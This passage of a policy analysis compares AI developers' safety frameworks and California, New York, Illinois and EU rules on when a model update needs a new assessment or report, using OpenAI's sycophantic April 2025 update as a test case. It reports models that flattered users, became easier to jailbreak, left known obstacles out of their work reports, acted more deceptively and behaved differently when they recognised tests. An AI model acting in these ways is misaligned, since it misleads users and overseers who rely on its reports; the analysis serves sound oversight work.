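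The six-month condition covered part of that gap. Anthropic had no good way to measure how much fine-tuning had added to a model's capabilities, so it counted calendar time. This measure is crude, since a model might change enormously in two months or hardly at all in a year. Its advantage is that the company tests the model again when the time is up, even if each update looked trivial and nobody suspects a problem.

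In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 of the policy, which is built around Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it also publishes an account of how that model changes the analysis. A periodic report can cover updates that nobody thought worth a separate review. But it may appear months after an update reaches users, and HH lasted only five days, so periodic reports are a good way to check a company's overall risk but a poor way to stop a particular update.

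Google relies more on a short check after training. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google also believes the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

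Google's staff examine versions of the model after a round of post-training. They consider where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may then run light versions of the danger tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. This screening largely avoids the circularity in OpenAI's framework because a test comes before the decision about whether the framework covers the update. However, Google promises only to check "various checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), which need not mean all of them, and it may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers.

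Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" for a new model trained from scratch. It promises the same for a significant update that used substantially more computing power than the last version with a report, or that crossed a risk threshold. New tools or new kinds of input also count if they materially increase dangerous capabilities. Meta gives no figure for a substantial increase in computing power, and the words "as appropriate" qualify the whole list.

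Meta also addresses A/B tests. If a version is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in an area of catastrophic risk, the company will make a preliminary assessment before giving it to even a limited share of users. This is sensible because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs access only once.

Separately from these reports, Meta requires a risk review of "new launches across the company", which must show before launch that risks are sufficiently mitigated. This review could be a much broader safeguard than the preparedness reports, but its coverage depends on whether Meta counts a retrained personality as a new launch.

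#### The choice of baseline

All these rules compare an update with an earlier baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the wording of the rule. Suppose a model scored 50 on a test of biological knowledge at its last full assessment. A score of 70 counts as dangerous, and any rise of more than 5 points requires a new assessment. The developer then releases five updates, each of which adds 4 points.

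| Version | Score | Rise over previous version | Rise over last fully assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assessed model | 50 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Update 4 | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Update 5 | 70 | 4 | 20 |

If staff compare each update with the one before it, the model reaches the danger level without another full assessment, whereas comparing it with the last fully assessed version triggers one at update 2. Google's rule uses that fixed baseline, as Anthropic's earlier policy did, and Meta applies the same idea to computing power. OpenAI does not specify a baseline for its "unexpectedly significant increases". In the footnote, it refers to a model it has already found to be below High, but does not say how many rounds of fine-tuning may separate that model from the new one.

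A fixed baseline can also go out of date when the model itself has not changed, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use the model, for example by connecting it to new software. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to reassess its evaluations as needed. Anthropic's six-month rule was firmer because it counted new ways of using the model as well as new training.

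### Borderline releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework. The model had a new name and was better at coding than GPT-4o, but OpenAI issued no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

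This argument is fairly strong for catastrophic risk. If OpenAI has tested o3 and found that it can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a less capable OpenAI model probably can't either. But a less capable model may still flatter more, lie more or give worse answers to someone in distress. Heidecke himself said that the safety considerations for GPT-4.1 were substantial, though different from those for frontier models.

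The same reasoning shows a gap in the framework's first example. OpenAI named o1 and o3 as frontier models. GPT-4o was older and weaker by then, but it was still ChatGPT's default. A rule aimed at the most capable models can therefore miss the one that most people use.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4, and published an addendum to the earlier system card. There it explained that the new model met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment, since effective compute had not risen fourfold and six months had not passed. Anthropic still ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities, published results and kept the protections it had applied to Opus 4.

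Both companies concluded that their rules did not require a full assessment, and both conclusions look reasonable. The public learned much more about Opus 4.1 because Anthropic did more than its policy required. An indicator that counted only assessments required by a company's framework would omit both models, and Anthropic would get no credit for its extra work.

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was publishing far more about releases of this sort. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model and has sections on medicinal chemistry and genomics. It includes Preparedness evaluations, among them tests of virology troubleshooting and of how coronaviruses enter cells. Specialised models like this are a good reason not to presume that fine-tuning is harmless, because extra training in biology is meant to make a model better at biology, one of the capabilities the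 framework tracks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, shows that a minor version number can be misleading. The card covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and contains a full Preparedness assessment. According to the main findings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to reach the High level in AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached. OpenAI defines that level as an effect on its research equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

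OpenAI also found changes that had little to do with capability. The new models had become easier to "jailbreak" (trick into answering requests they should refuse), so the company adjusted their refusals. The models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

The weaker resistance to jailbreaks affects how OpenAI's rule could be read. Suppose a model is already at High and has a safeguards report, and an update leaves its capability unchanged. The update reaches no new threshold, but it may still need a new assessment, because the report may count the model's trained refusals as a protection, and new post-training can weaken those refusals. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the old report then no longer "addresses" the risk, so the rule would cover the update. It would have to test the refusals to find out whether they had weakened.

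### The GPT-4o update under each rule

HH is a useful test case because it involved substantial retraining and damaged the product. The comparison is hypothetical for every company except OpenAI, and Google's version 3.1 appeared a year later.

| Framework | What calls for a new assessment or report | Likely result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Not covered |
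| Anthropic, policy in force in 2025 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | Covered, because of the time |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A regular date, or a significantly more capable model | Discussed in the next report, after the rollback |
| Google, version 3.1 | A material gain in capability that undermines the case for accepting the risk | A short check but no full assessment |
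| Meta, version 2 | Much more computing power, a crossed threshold, or a material gain in dangerous capability | No new report |

OpenAI claimed in its release notes that the update improved problem-solving in science and mathematics. That might count as a material increase in performance under Google's rule. But it seems unlikely to undermine the justification for accepting GPT-4o's risks, because OpenAI already had much stronger reasoning models in use.

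More surprisingly, HH would have received a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's old policy simply because so much time had passed, unless OpenAI had repeated the full set of tests within the previous six months. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, more than eight months before HH, and had retrained the model several times since.

HH would probably have passed that assessment, since nothing in the public record suggests that it had dangerous capabilities. The six-month rule would have improved change coverage but would not have narrowed the gap in risk coverage.

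### Why capability tests miss a change of personality

Testers who look for dangerous capabilities try to find the most that a model can do. OpenAI runs these evaluations with the highest settings and the best available tools, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons. A determined attacker might get past the refusals, so it makes sense to measure the model's capabilities without them.

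But this method leaves out the model's habits by design. HH and its predecessor GG might have scored identically on chemistry knowledge while giving very different answers to a person who had stopped taking medication. Flattery is what researchers call a propensity, something a model tends to do in ordinary conversation without anyone pushing it. A test of maximum ability can't detect it.

Google's framework considers a model's propensities when judging whether the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is acceptable, but only once the model has reached a threshold for relevant capabilities. Under the framework, a model too weak to be dangerous in this way can have almost any behavioral tendencies.

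#### Persuasion leaves the framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion, a category with some connection to HH. In its August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other categories. OpenAI removed persuasion in Version 2 of the framework, nine days before releasing HH.

OpenAI's two reasons were that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which include a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also promised to keep studying how models relate to people, including the effects on emotional well-being.

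The removal probably made no difference to HH, although the timing looks bad. OpenAI's persuasion tests for GPT-4o had measured whether the model could change people's political opinions. A flattering model does nearly the opposite, adopting the opinion the user already has. Google still has a category for harmful manipulation, but it would probably have missed HH too, because Google defines the risk as misuse of a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm, and nobody was misusing HH.

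#### The case for limiting these frameworks to severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this high threshold so that the worst risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It also requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Google and Meta likewise leave lesser risks to other policies.

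This is a reasonable way to divide the work. The people who assess whether a model could help start a pandemic should not have to spend time reviewing its use of emoji. Some harms are also harder to reverse than others. OpenAI withdrew HH in about a day, but no company can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once somebody has copied them.

The argument's weak point is its treatment of scale. If a new personality gravely harmed one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, 5,000 people would suffer, which meets OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. There is no evidence that HH did this, but a fault that looks mild in a single conversation can be severe across a whole product. A rollback would prevent further injuries but would not undo those already caused.

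Even so, putting flattery into the Preparedness Framework might be a mistake. Its thresholds, unrestricted versions of the model and deep dives suit a different kind of danger. A separate trigger for behaviour would work better. An update that does worse than its baseline on honesty, flattery or the treatment of vulnerable users would go to full review, regardless of any change in its capability.

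OpenAI already has many of the tools needed to review updates. Its *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tests whose results the company tracks across model generations and deployments to find where behaviour has become worse. The tests cover, among other things, misleading users and breaking the principles of the Model Spec, which prohibits sycophancy.

In September 2026 OpenAI also held back an update because of its behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, but Saachi Jain, who by then led safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users about its work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the model was reportedly more deceptive than earlier versions. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI is now willing to block a release because of a model's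 behaviour. But these faults were more alarming than flattery, so the case does not show that OpenAI would also hold back an update that was only sycophantic.

A fixed set of behavioural tests can find only the faults its designers had in mind, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the company had some reason to expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remain useful for comparing an update with its baseline, which is the comparison a trigger depends on.

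### OpenAI's reviews by stage in 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin and other journalists called this a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had learned that a model could do serious harm before release, which a framework centred on the decision to deploy comes too late to prevent.

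The replacement was still in progress that autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

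OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in November, when it applied them to GPT-6.2. That framework "remains the foundation" for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of the same approach to specific legal obligations.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, describes a different kind of trigger. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

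This kind of trigger has a clear advantage over the 2025 rule because nobody has to predict whether capability has jumped. Staff only need to know that a model is about to move from the laboratory to employees, or from employees to the public. Both events are easy to see and record, which also makes completed reviews easier to count.

It is less clear how the stages apply to updates of a public model. A newly trained snapshot begins in research, so on a plain reading it would need one review before employees use it and another before the public does. But OpenAI might treat it as a new edition of a model that has already gone through the stages. The August 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ChatGPT users received under the old name, could fit either description. The post is also about frontier models, and the model with the most users in April 2025 was not one of them.

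Changes that need no training fit the scheme worst. When OpenAI rewrites a system prompt, alters the router or adds a memory feature to a public model, there is no later stage for the model to enter. Some of these changes could still come under the 2025 framework, which covers "significant new features" and other changes in deployment that make an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". Someone at the company has to decide when a change meets that description.

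## When the law treats a model as modified

Since January 2026, California law has required the developers of the largest AI models to publish reports on some updates as well as on new models. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with nearly the same wording, and the European Union has its own rules. Under the American laws, a large developer still has much of the say over which updates require a report. But it must publish how it decides, and a state can seek penalties if the developer ignores its own rule.

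### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines "frontier model" and "deploy", but not "substantially modified".

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly too few to qualify, and then uses 0.3 × 10²⁵ on each update. The fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, so the law now covers the model even though no single update was large.

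SB 53 has no such running total for deciding whether a model it already covers has changed substantially. It also sets no baseline, so a long series of small changes might never require a report.

The report itself can be short. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer, which is one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise four things:

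- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to meet its own safety framework

A system card that contains this information is enough.

Publishing a report is a weaker requirement than completing a review, because no official has to approve the report and SB 53 sets no minimum list of tests. The developer summarises whatever assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework calls for no new assessment of an update, there may be little to summarise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told lawmakers in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks.

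The deadline is stricter than some past practice. In October 2025, OpenAI published safety scores for an update to GPT-5 Instant after it had begun the rollout. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a developer that did this today with a substantially modified frontier model would miss the deadline.

#### Whether a user trial counts

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model. This exclusion clearly covers an outside laboratory that tests a model before release. It's less clear whether it covers an A/B test, because the company is giving customers the new version to compare it with the old one, but the customers are using it for their ordinary work.

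Whether a trial counts as deployment could affect many people. If ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users, a trial on 1% of them reaches 5 million. If the trial counts as deployment, the report is due before the trial starts. Otherwise, the company could give all those people the new version first and publish the report on the day of the full release.

### Each company's own definition

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. The company therefore writes its own test, and the law requires the company to follow it.

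Under the final text of California's *SB 53*, a large developer that violates its own framework or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still choose a lenient rule, but it would have to disclose a switch to one after an embarrassing update.

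There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A fixed legal definition could be outdated within months, and a rule that suits a company with one large model may not suit a company that releases a dozen small ones. Publishing the tests also lets outsiders compare them. The bill's supporters had already accepted many compromises to reduce opposition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions included independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million.

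The drawback is that two companies can make identical updates and have to write different numbers of reports. The stricter company will publish more and give critics more to examine. The number of reports on modified models would depend on where each company set its threshold as well as how many important changes it made.

A smaller frontier developer has even less guidance. It must publish the basic report for a substantially modified model, but it doesn't have to publish a framework, so it has no duty to explain how it applies the phrase "substantially modified." The penalty clause covers only large developers.

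If a case reached court and the company had no clear rule, a judge would have to interpret the law's wording. An older California law on training data, AB 2013, broadly defines a similar term, "substantial modification", as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would very probably meet that definition. But the company could reply that legislators knew of the older definition and chose not to repeat it.

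SB 53's rule for counting computing power refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The word "other" suggests that legislators regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material modifications. But "material" may be a lower standard than "substantial", and almost every personality update involves some fine-tuning.

California's yearly review of the law is unlikely to settle when an update needs a report, because it does not cover the phrase that determines this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

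### New York and Illinois

New York added this requirement to its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, by amendment. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's. The transparency report, which covers substantially modified models, had "no counterpart in the original law", according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

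The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the phrase without defining it. It requires the same two-part report, with the same deadline, as California's SB 53. But a large developer must describe "in detail" how it decides that a model has been modified enough for the phrase to apply, while SB 53 requires only a description. A vague sentence about case-by-case judgment might therefore be harder to defend in New York.

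The more important difference is that New York lets an office in its Department of Financial Services make rules under the act. The office could define "substantially modified", name a baseline or list kinds of update that always count, without waiting for legislators to amend the statute. It may also consider requiring further reports. The office does not have to do any of this, but its power to make rules makes New York a better place than California to settle the definition.

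Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The act repeats California's phrase and, like California's law, does not define it. It also makes Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster note in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Maximum penalty | Main addition to California's wording |
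|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | – |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | An office that can make detailed rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | A yearly independent audit |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. A $1 million penalty is small for companies that earn billions of dollars, and the publicity from a state lawsuit would probably matter more.

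#### What an Illinois auditor could check

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the part of the act that covers frameworks and transparency reports. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

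Auditing could do more than the reporting duty itself to ensure that changes are covered. Outsiders can see the reports a company publishes, but not the updates it decided needed no report. An auditor could ask for the internal list of updates, apply the company's rule to each one and look for missing reports. The act does not spell out this procedure, so its effect will depend largely on how thorough the auditors are.

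The auditor would still be applying the developer's own definition of substantial modification. If a framework counts only a tenfold increase in computing power as a substantial modification, even a flawless audit would find full compliance and hardly any reports. The audit report must include recommendations where the developer has materially departed from its obligations, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer's definition is good.

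Sources also disagree about when the Illinois duties start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 for the framework and audit duties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 for transparency reports as well. The text the legislature passed applies the 2028 date to the framework and the audit, but not to the reports. If that reading is right, Illinois requires developers to report on substantially modified models throughout 2027 but doesn't require them to explain how they identify those models until 2028.

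The gap may not matter much in practice. A large developer that operates in California already needs a framework with this explanation, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together form a de facto national standard. Companies have little reason to write a different definition for each state, so a detailed rule from New York's office could guide decisions about updates nationwide.

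### Three separate rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act and its supporting documents use several easily confused terms for a changed system or model.

#### High-risk systems

The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for certain changes to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Once these rules apply, the provider of a substantially modified system will need a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. Medical device regulators also use this approach.

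A general chatbot is not a high-risk system just because it has many users, so this rule would not normally cover a personality update to ChatGPT. Such an update might still matter indirectly. Suppose a recruitment company builds its ranking tool on a chatbot developer's model, and the developer retrains the model to be more encouraging. If the tool then gives weak applicants much higher marks, the recruitment company may have a substantially modified system even though it hasn't changed its own software.

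#### The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. The European Commission published its interpretation of that part in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, but a developer would be unwise to ignore them.

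According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines say that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. On this reading, anything the original provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model.

Under European law, therefore, two products that a company markets under different names may be one model if they share a pre-training run, and GPT-4o would still be the same model after five major updates. An indicator that counted only new models by this definition would have a very small denominator. But a company can't escape responsibility for an update by claiming it is a different model, because the original provider's duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle.

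Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm). The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, as Freshfields explain in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

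Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and another company retrains it with 1.2 × 10²⁵. The threshold is 1 × 10²⁵, so the second company becomes a provider, with duties limited to its modification. If the original developer did the same retraining, the result would still legally count as the same model.

It isn't entirely clear whether a smaller modification can also count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats one-third as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider and says most fine-tuning will probably fall below it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case judgment in which one-third serves as a presumption. Either way, computing power is a poor measure of some dangers, because a short round of training can weaken a model's refusals while staying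 far below the threshold.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risk, a developer documents a model's risks and protections in a Model Report and must update it when certain things change. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, shows how one large developer has applied these terms.

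### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as its official safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its European one. For models subject to the AI Act, the company will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities
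- the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk
- a serious incident occurs

This test is better than measuring the size of the change, because a small update can remove the one protection a safety argument depended on, while a large update can leave the argument intact. The test also covers changes outside the weights, such as connecting an old model to new tools. The phrase "substantially modified version" does not clearly cover those changes.

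It works best if the company has written down what its argument depends on. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Suppose the justification for a model with dangerous biological knowledge assumes that the model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests. If a routine update lowers the rate to 96%, nobody needs to debate whether the update was substantial, because it has broken a condition the company set in advance. But OpenAI does not promise to publish these conditions.

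OpenAI's framework sets looser timing than the American laws. OpenAI will revise the report "as appropriate" after completing a risk assessment, with no deadline tied to the release of the updated model. Users could therefore have the new version before OpenAI revises the report.

#### The check every six months

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, even if nobody has raised a concern. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

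1. The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update of the report.
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 of the Code of Practice.

The first exception has a sensible fixed baseline, the model's state when the report was last updated, but it depends only on capabilities. A model that had become far more prone to flatter users without getting any better at chemistry or hacking would qualify for the exception.

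The second makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, since a report that will soon be obsolete is a poor use of staff time. But companies often keep older models in use for months, sometimes for their free users. In that case, a report on the new model can't substitute for an updated report on the model most people use.

The third exception spares a developer from repeating work on a model that it has good reason to consider no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-4.1, and the same limit applies here, because a model that is no more dangerous in this sense may still treat vulnerable users worse.

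#### Light tests after an update

Separately from full risk assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. These evaluations can show whether the company needs more protections or must update the Model Report.

These light tests would make the rest of the scheme reliable. A company usually needs some evidence before it has reasonable grounds to think that an update has undermined its safety argument, and a quick set of tests on every updated model would provide that evidence. But OpenAI has made these tests optional. It promises to act on the evidence but doesn't quite promise to collect it, and its Preparedness Framework has the same weakness. OpenAI could fix most of the problem by changing "may" to "will".

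#### The missing California criterion

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified and so needs a report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not use the phrase "substantially modified". Its clearest criteria for updating a report apply to models "that are subject to the EU AI Act".

OpenAI could defend the document in two ways. First, it treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same thing, so the European criteria may in practice serve for both, especially since the company offers largely the same models in Europe and California. Second, the light evaluations help it decide whether to update a report, and the framework does not limit them to Europe.

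The defence is plausible but incomplete. The European criteria cover when to revise an existing report, whereas the question under SB 53 is when a modified version needs a report upon release. A reader of OpenAI's framework can't tell whether a new personality, a new snapshot under an old name or a 10% rise in a coding score would require one. One more paragraph would settle this, and a New York regulator who expects a detailed description might well ask for it.

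### METR's model framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template that a developer could adapt to the Code of Practice. It draws mainly on the Code's third draft. METR does not present it as an ideal framework, and nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance.

The template includes reassessment after material changes in its standards for good model evaluation, alongside safety margins and tests by independent assessors. This placement is useful because a test result describes the version the developer tested, so it becomes weaker evidence as the model changes. The template covers "safely derived models" separately, among the processes for discovering risks.

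METR's template also includes exploratory research and open-ended red teaming to find unforeseen risks. Open-ended testing would have given OpenAI's reviewers a recognised way to investigate their sense that the April 2025 model was slightly off. But the template's main categories cover only large-scale harm, so flattery would not have been a reason to stop the release.

### Three updates under each rule

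Three examples illustrate the differences. In each, the original developer changes a general chatbot that the law already covers. The first change is retraining the chatbot's personality, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The second is editing the system prompt. The third is a round of post-training that makes the model much better at finding weaknesses in software. "Clear" means that the rule clearly calls for a new or updated report or assessment.

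| Rule | Personality retraining | System prompt edit | Large capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Arguable | Outside | Clear |
| New York RAISE Act | Arguable | Outside | Clear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Arguable | Outside | Clear |
| AI Act, substantial modification of high-risk systems | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| EU guidelines, creation of a new model | Outside | Outside | Outside |
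| Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Arguable | Arguable | Clear |

A large capability gain clearly counts as a substantial modification under the state laws, even though they don't define the term. The laws exist to inform the public about catastrophic risk, and a company would struggle to explain why a model with new hacking abilities was not substantially modified. OpenAI lists this kind of change as its first example of a reason to update a Model Report.

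If another company made the same improvement, the European guidelines might treat it as a provider. They clearly would if the improvement used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but below that threshold the question is arguable.

Personality retraining is harder to classify. It changes the weights, often through reinforcement learning, and users may feel that they are talking to a different model, which supports calling the change substantial in the ordinary sense. A company could answer that the state laws are about catastrophic risk, which a warmer tone doesn't affect. Under the Code, the answer depends on whether retraining has weakened something the safety argument relied on, such as the model's refusals.

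Even if SB 53 had required a report for the GPT-4o update, the report would not have had to mention flattery. The law limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Even a large total harm would not fit this definition if it were spread over thousands of separate conversations.

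The states' incident rules would not have filled the gap either. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the definition covers events such as a catastrophe, a stolen or altered model that leads to injury, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. It does not cover ordinary flattery by a model, even when the flattery encourages someone to stop taking medication.

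The state laws don't cover the system prompt edit because they apply to modified versions of a model, and a system prompt is part of the model's input. OpenAI's framework could cover an edit that removed an important safety instruction, but a new instruction about tone would rarely qualify, so the table marks that cell as arguable. OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt late on 27 April 2025 changed the answers that hundreds of millions of people could receive, but it would probably not have required a report under any of the three state laws, even if all of them had been in force.

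## Changes that leave the model's weights alone: prompts, routing and serving

The American state laws require reports on modified models, but not on changes to system prompts, routers or servers. Several such changes have altered the responses many people got from a chatbot. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published explanations of changes like these, which give fairly good evidence on whether any of them should count as launches.

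### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone edited its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI announced on the evening of 15 May that it had reversed the edit, which was live for less than two days.

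xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented it. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and it published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had blamed an unauthorised modification for an earlier incident in February too, as The Decoder (2025) noted. A rule that every prompt edit needs a review achieves little if staff can publish an edit without one.

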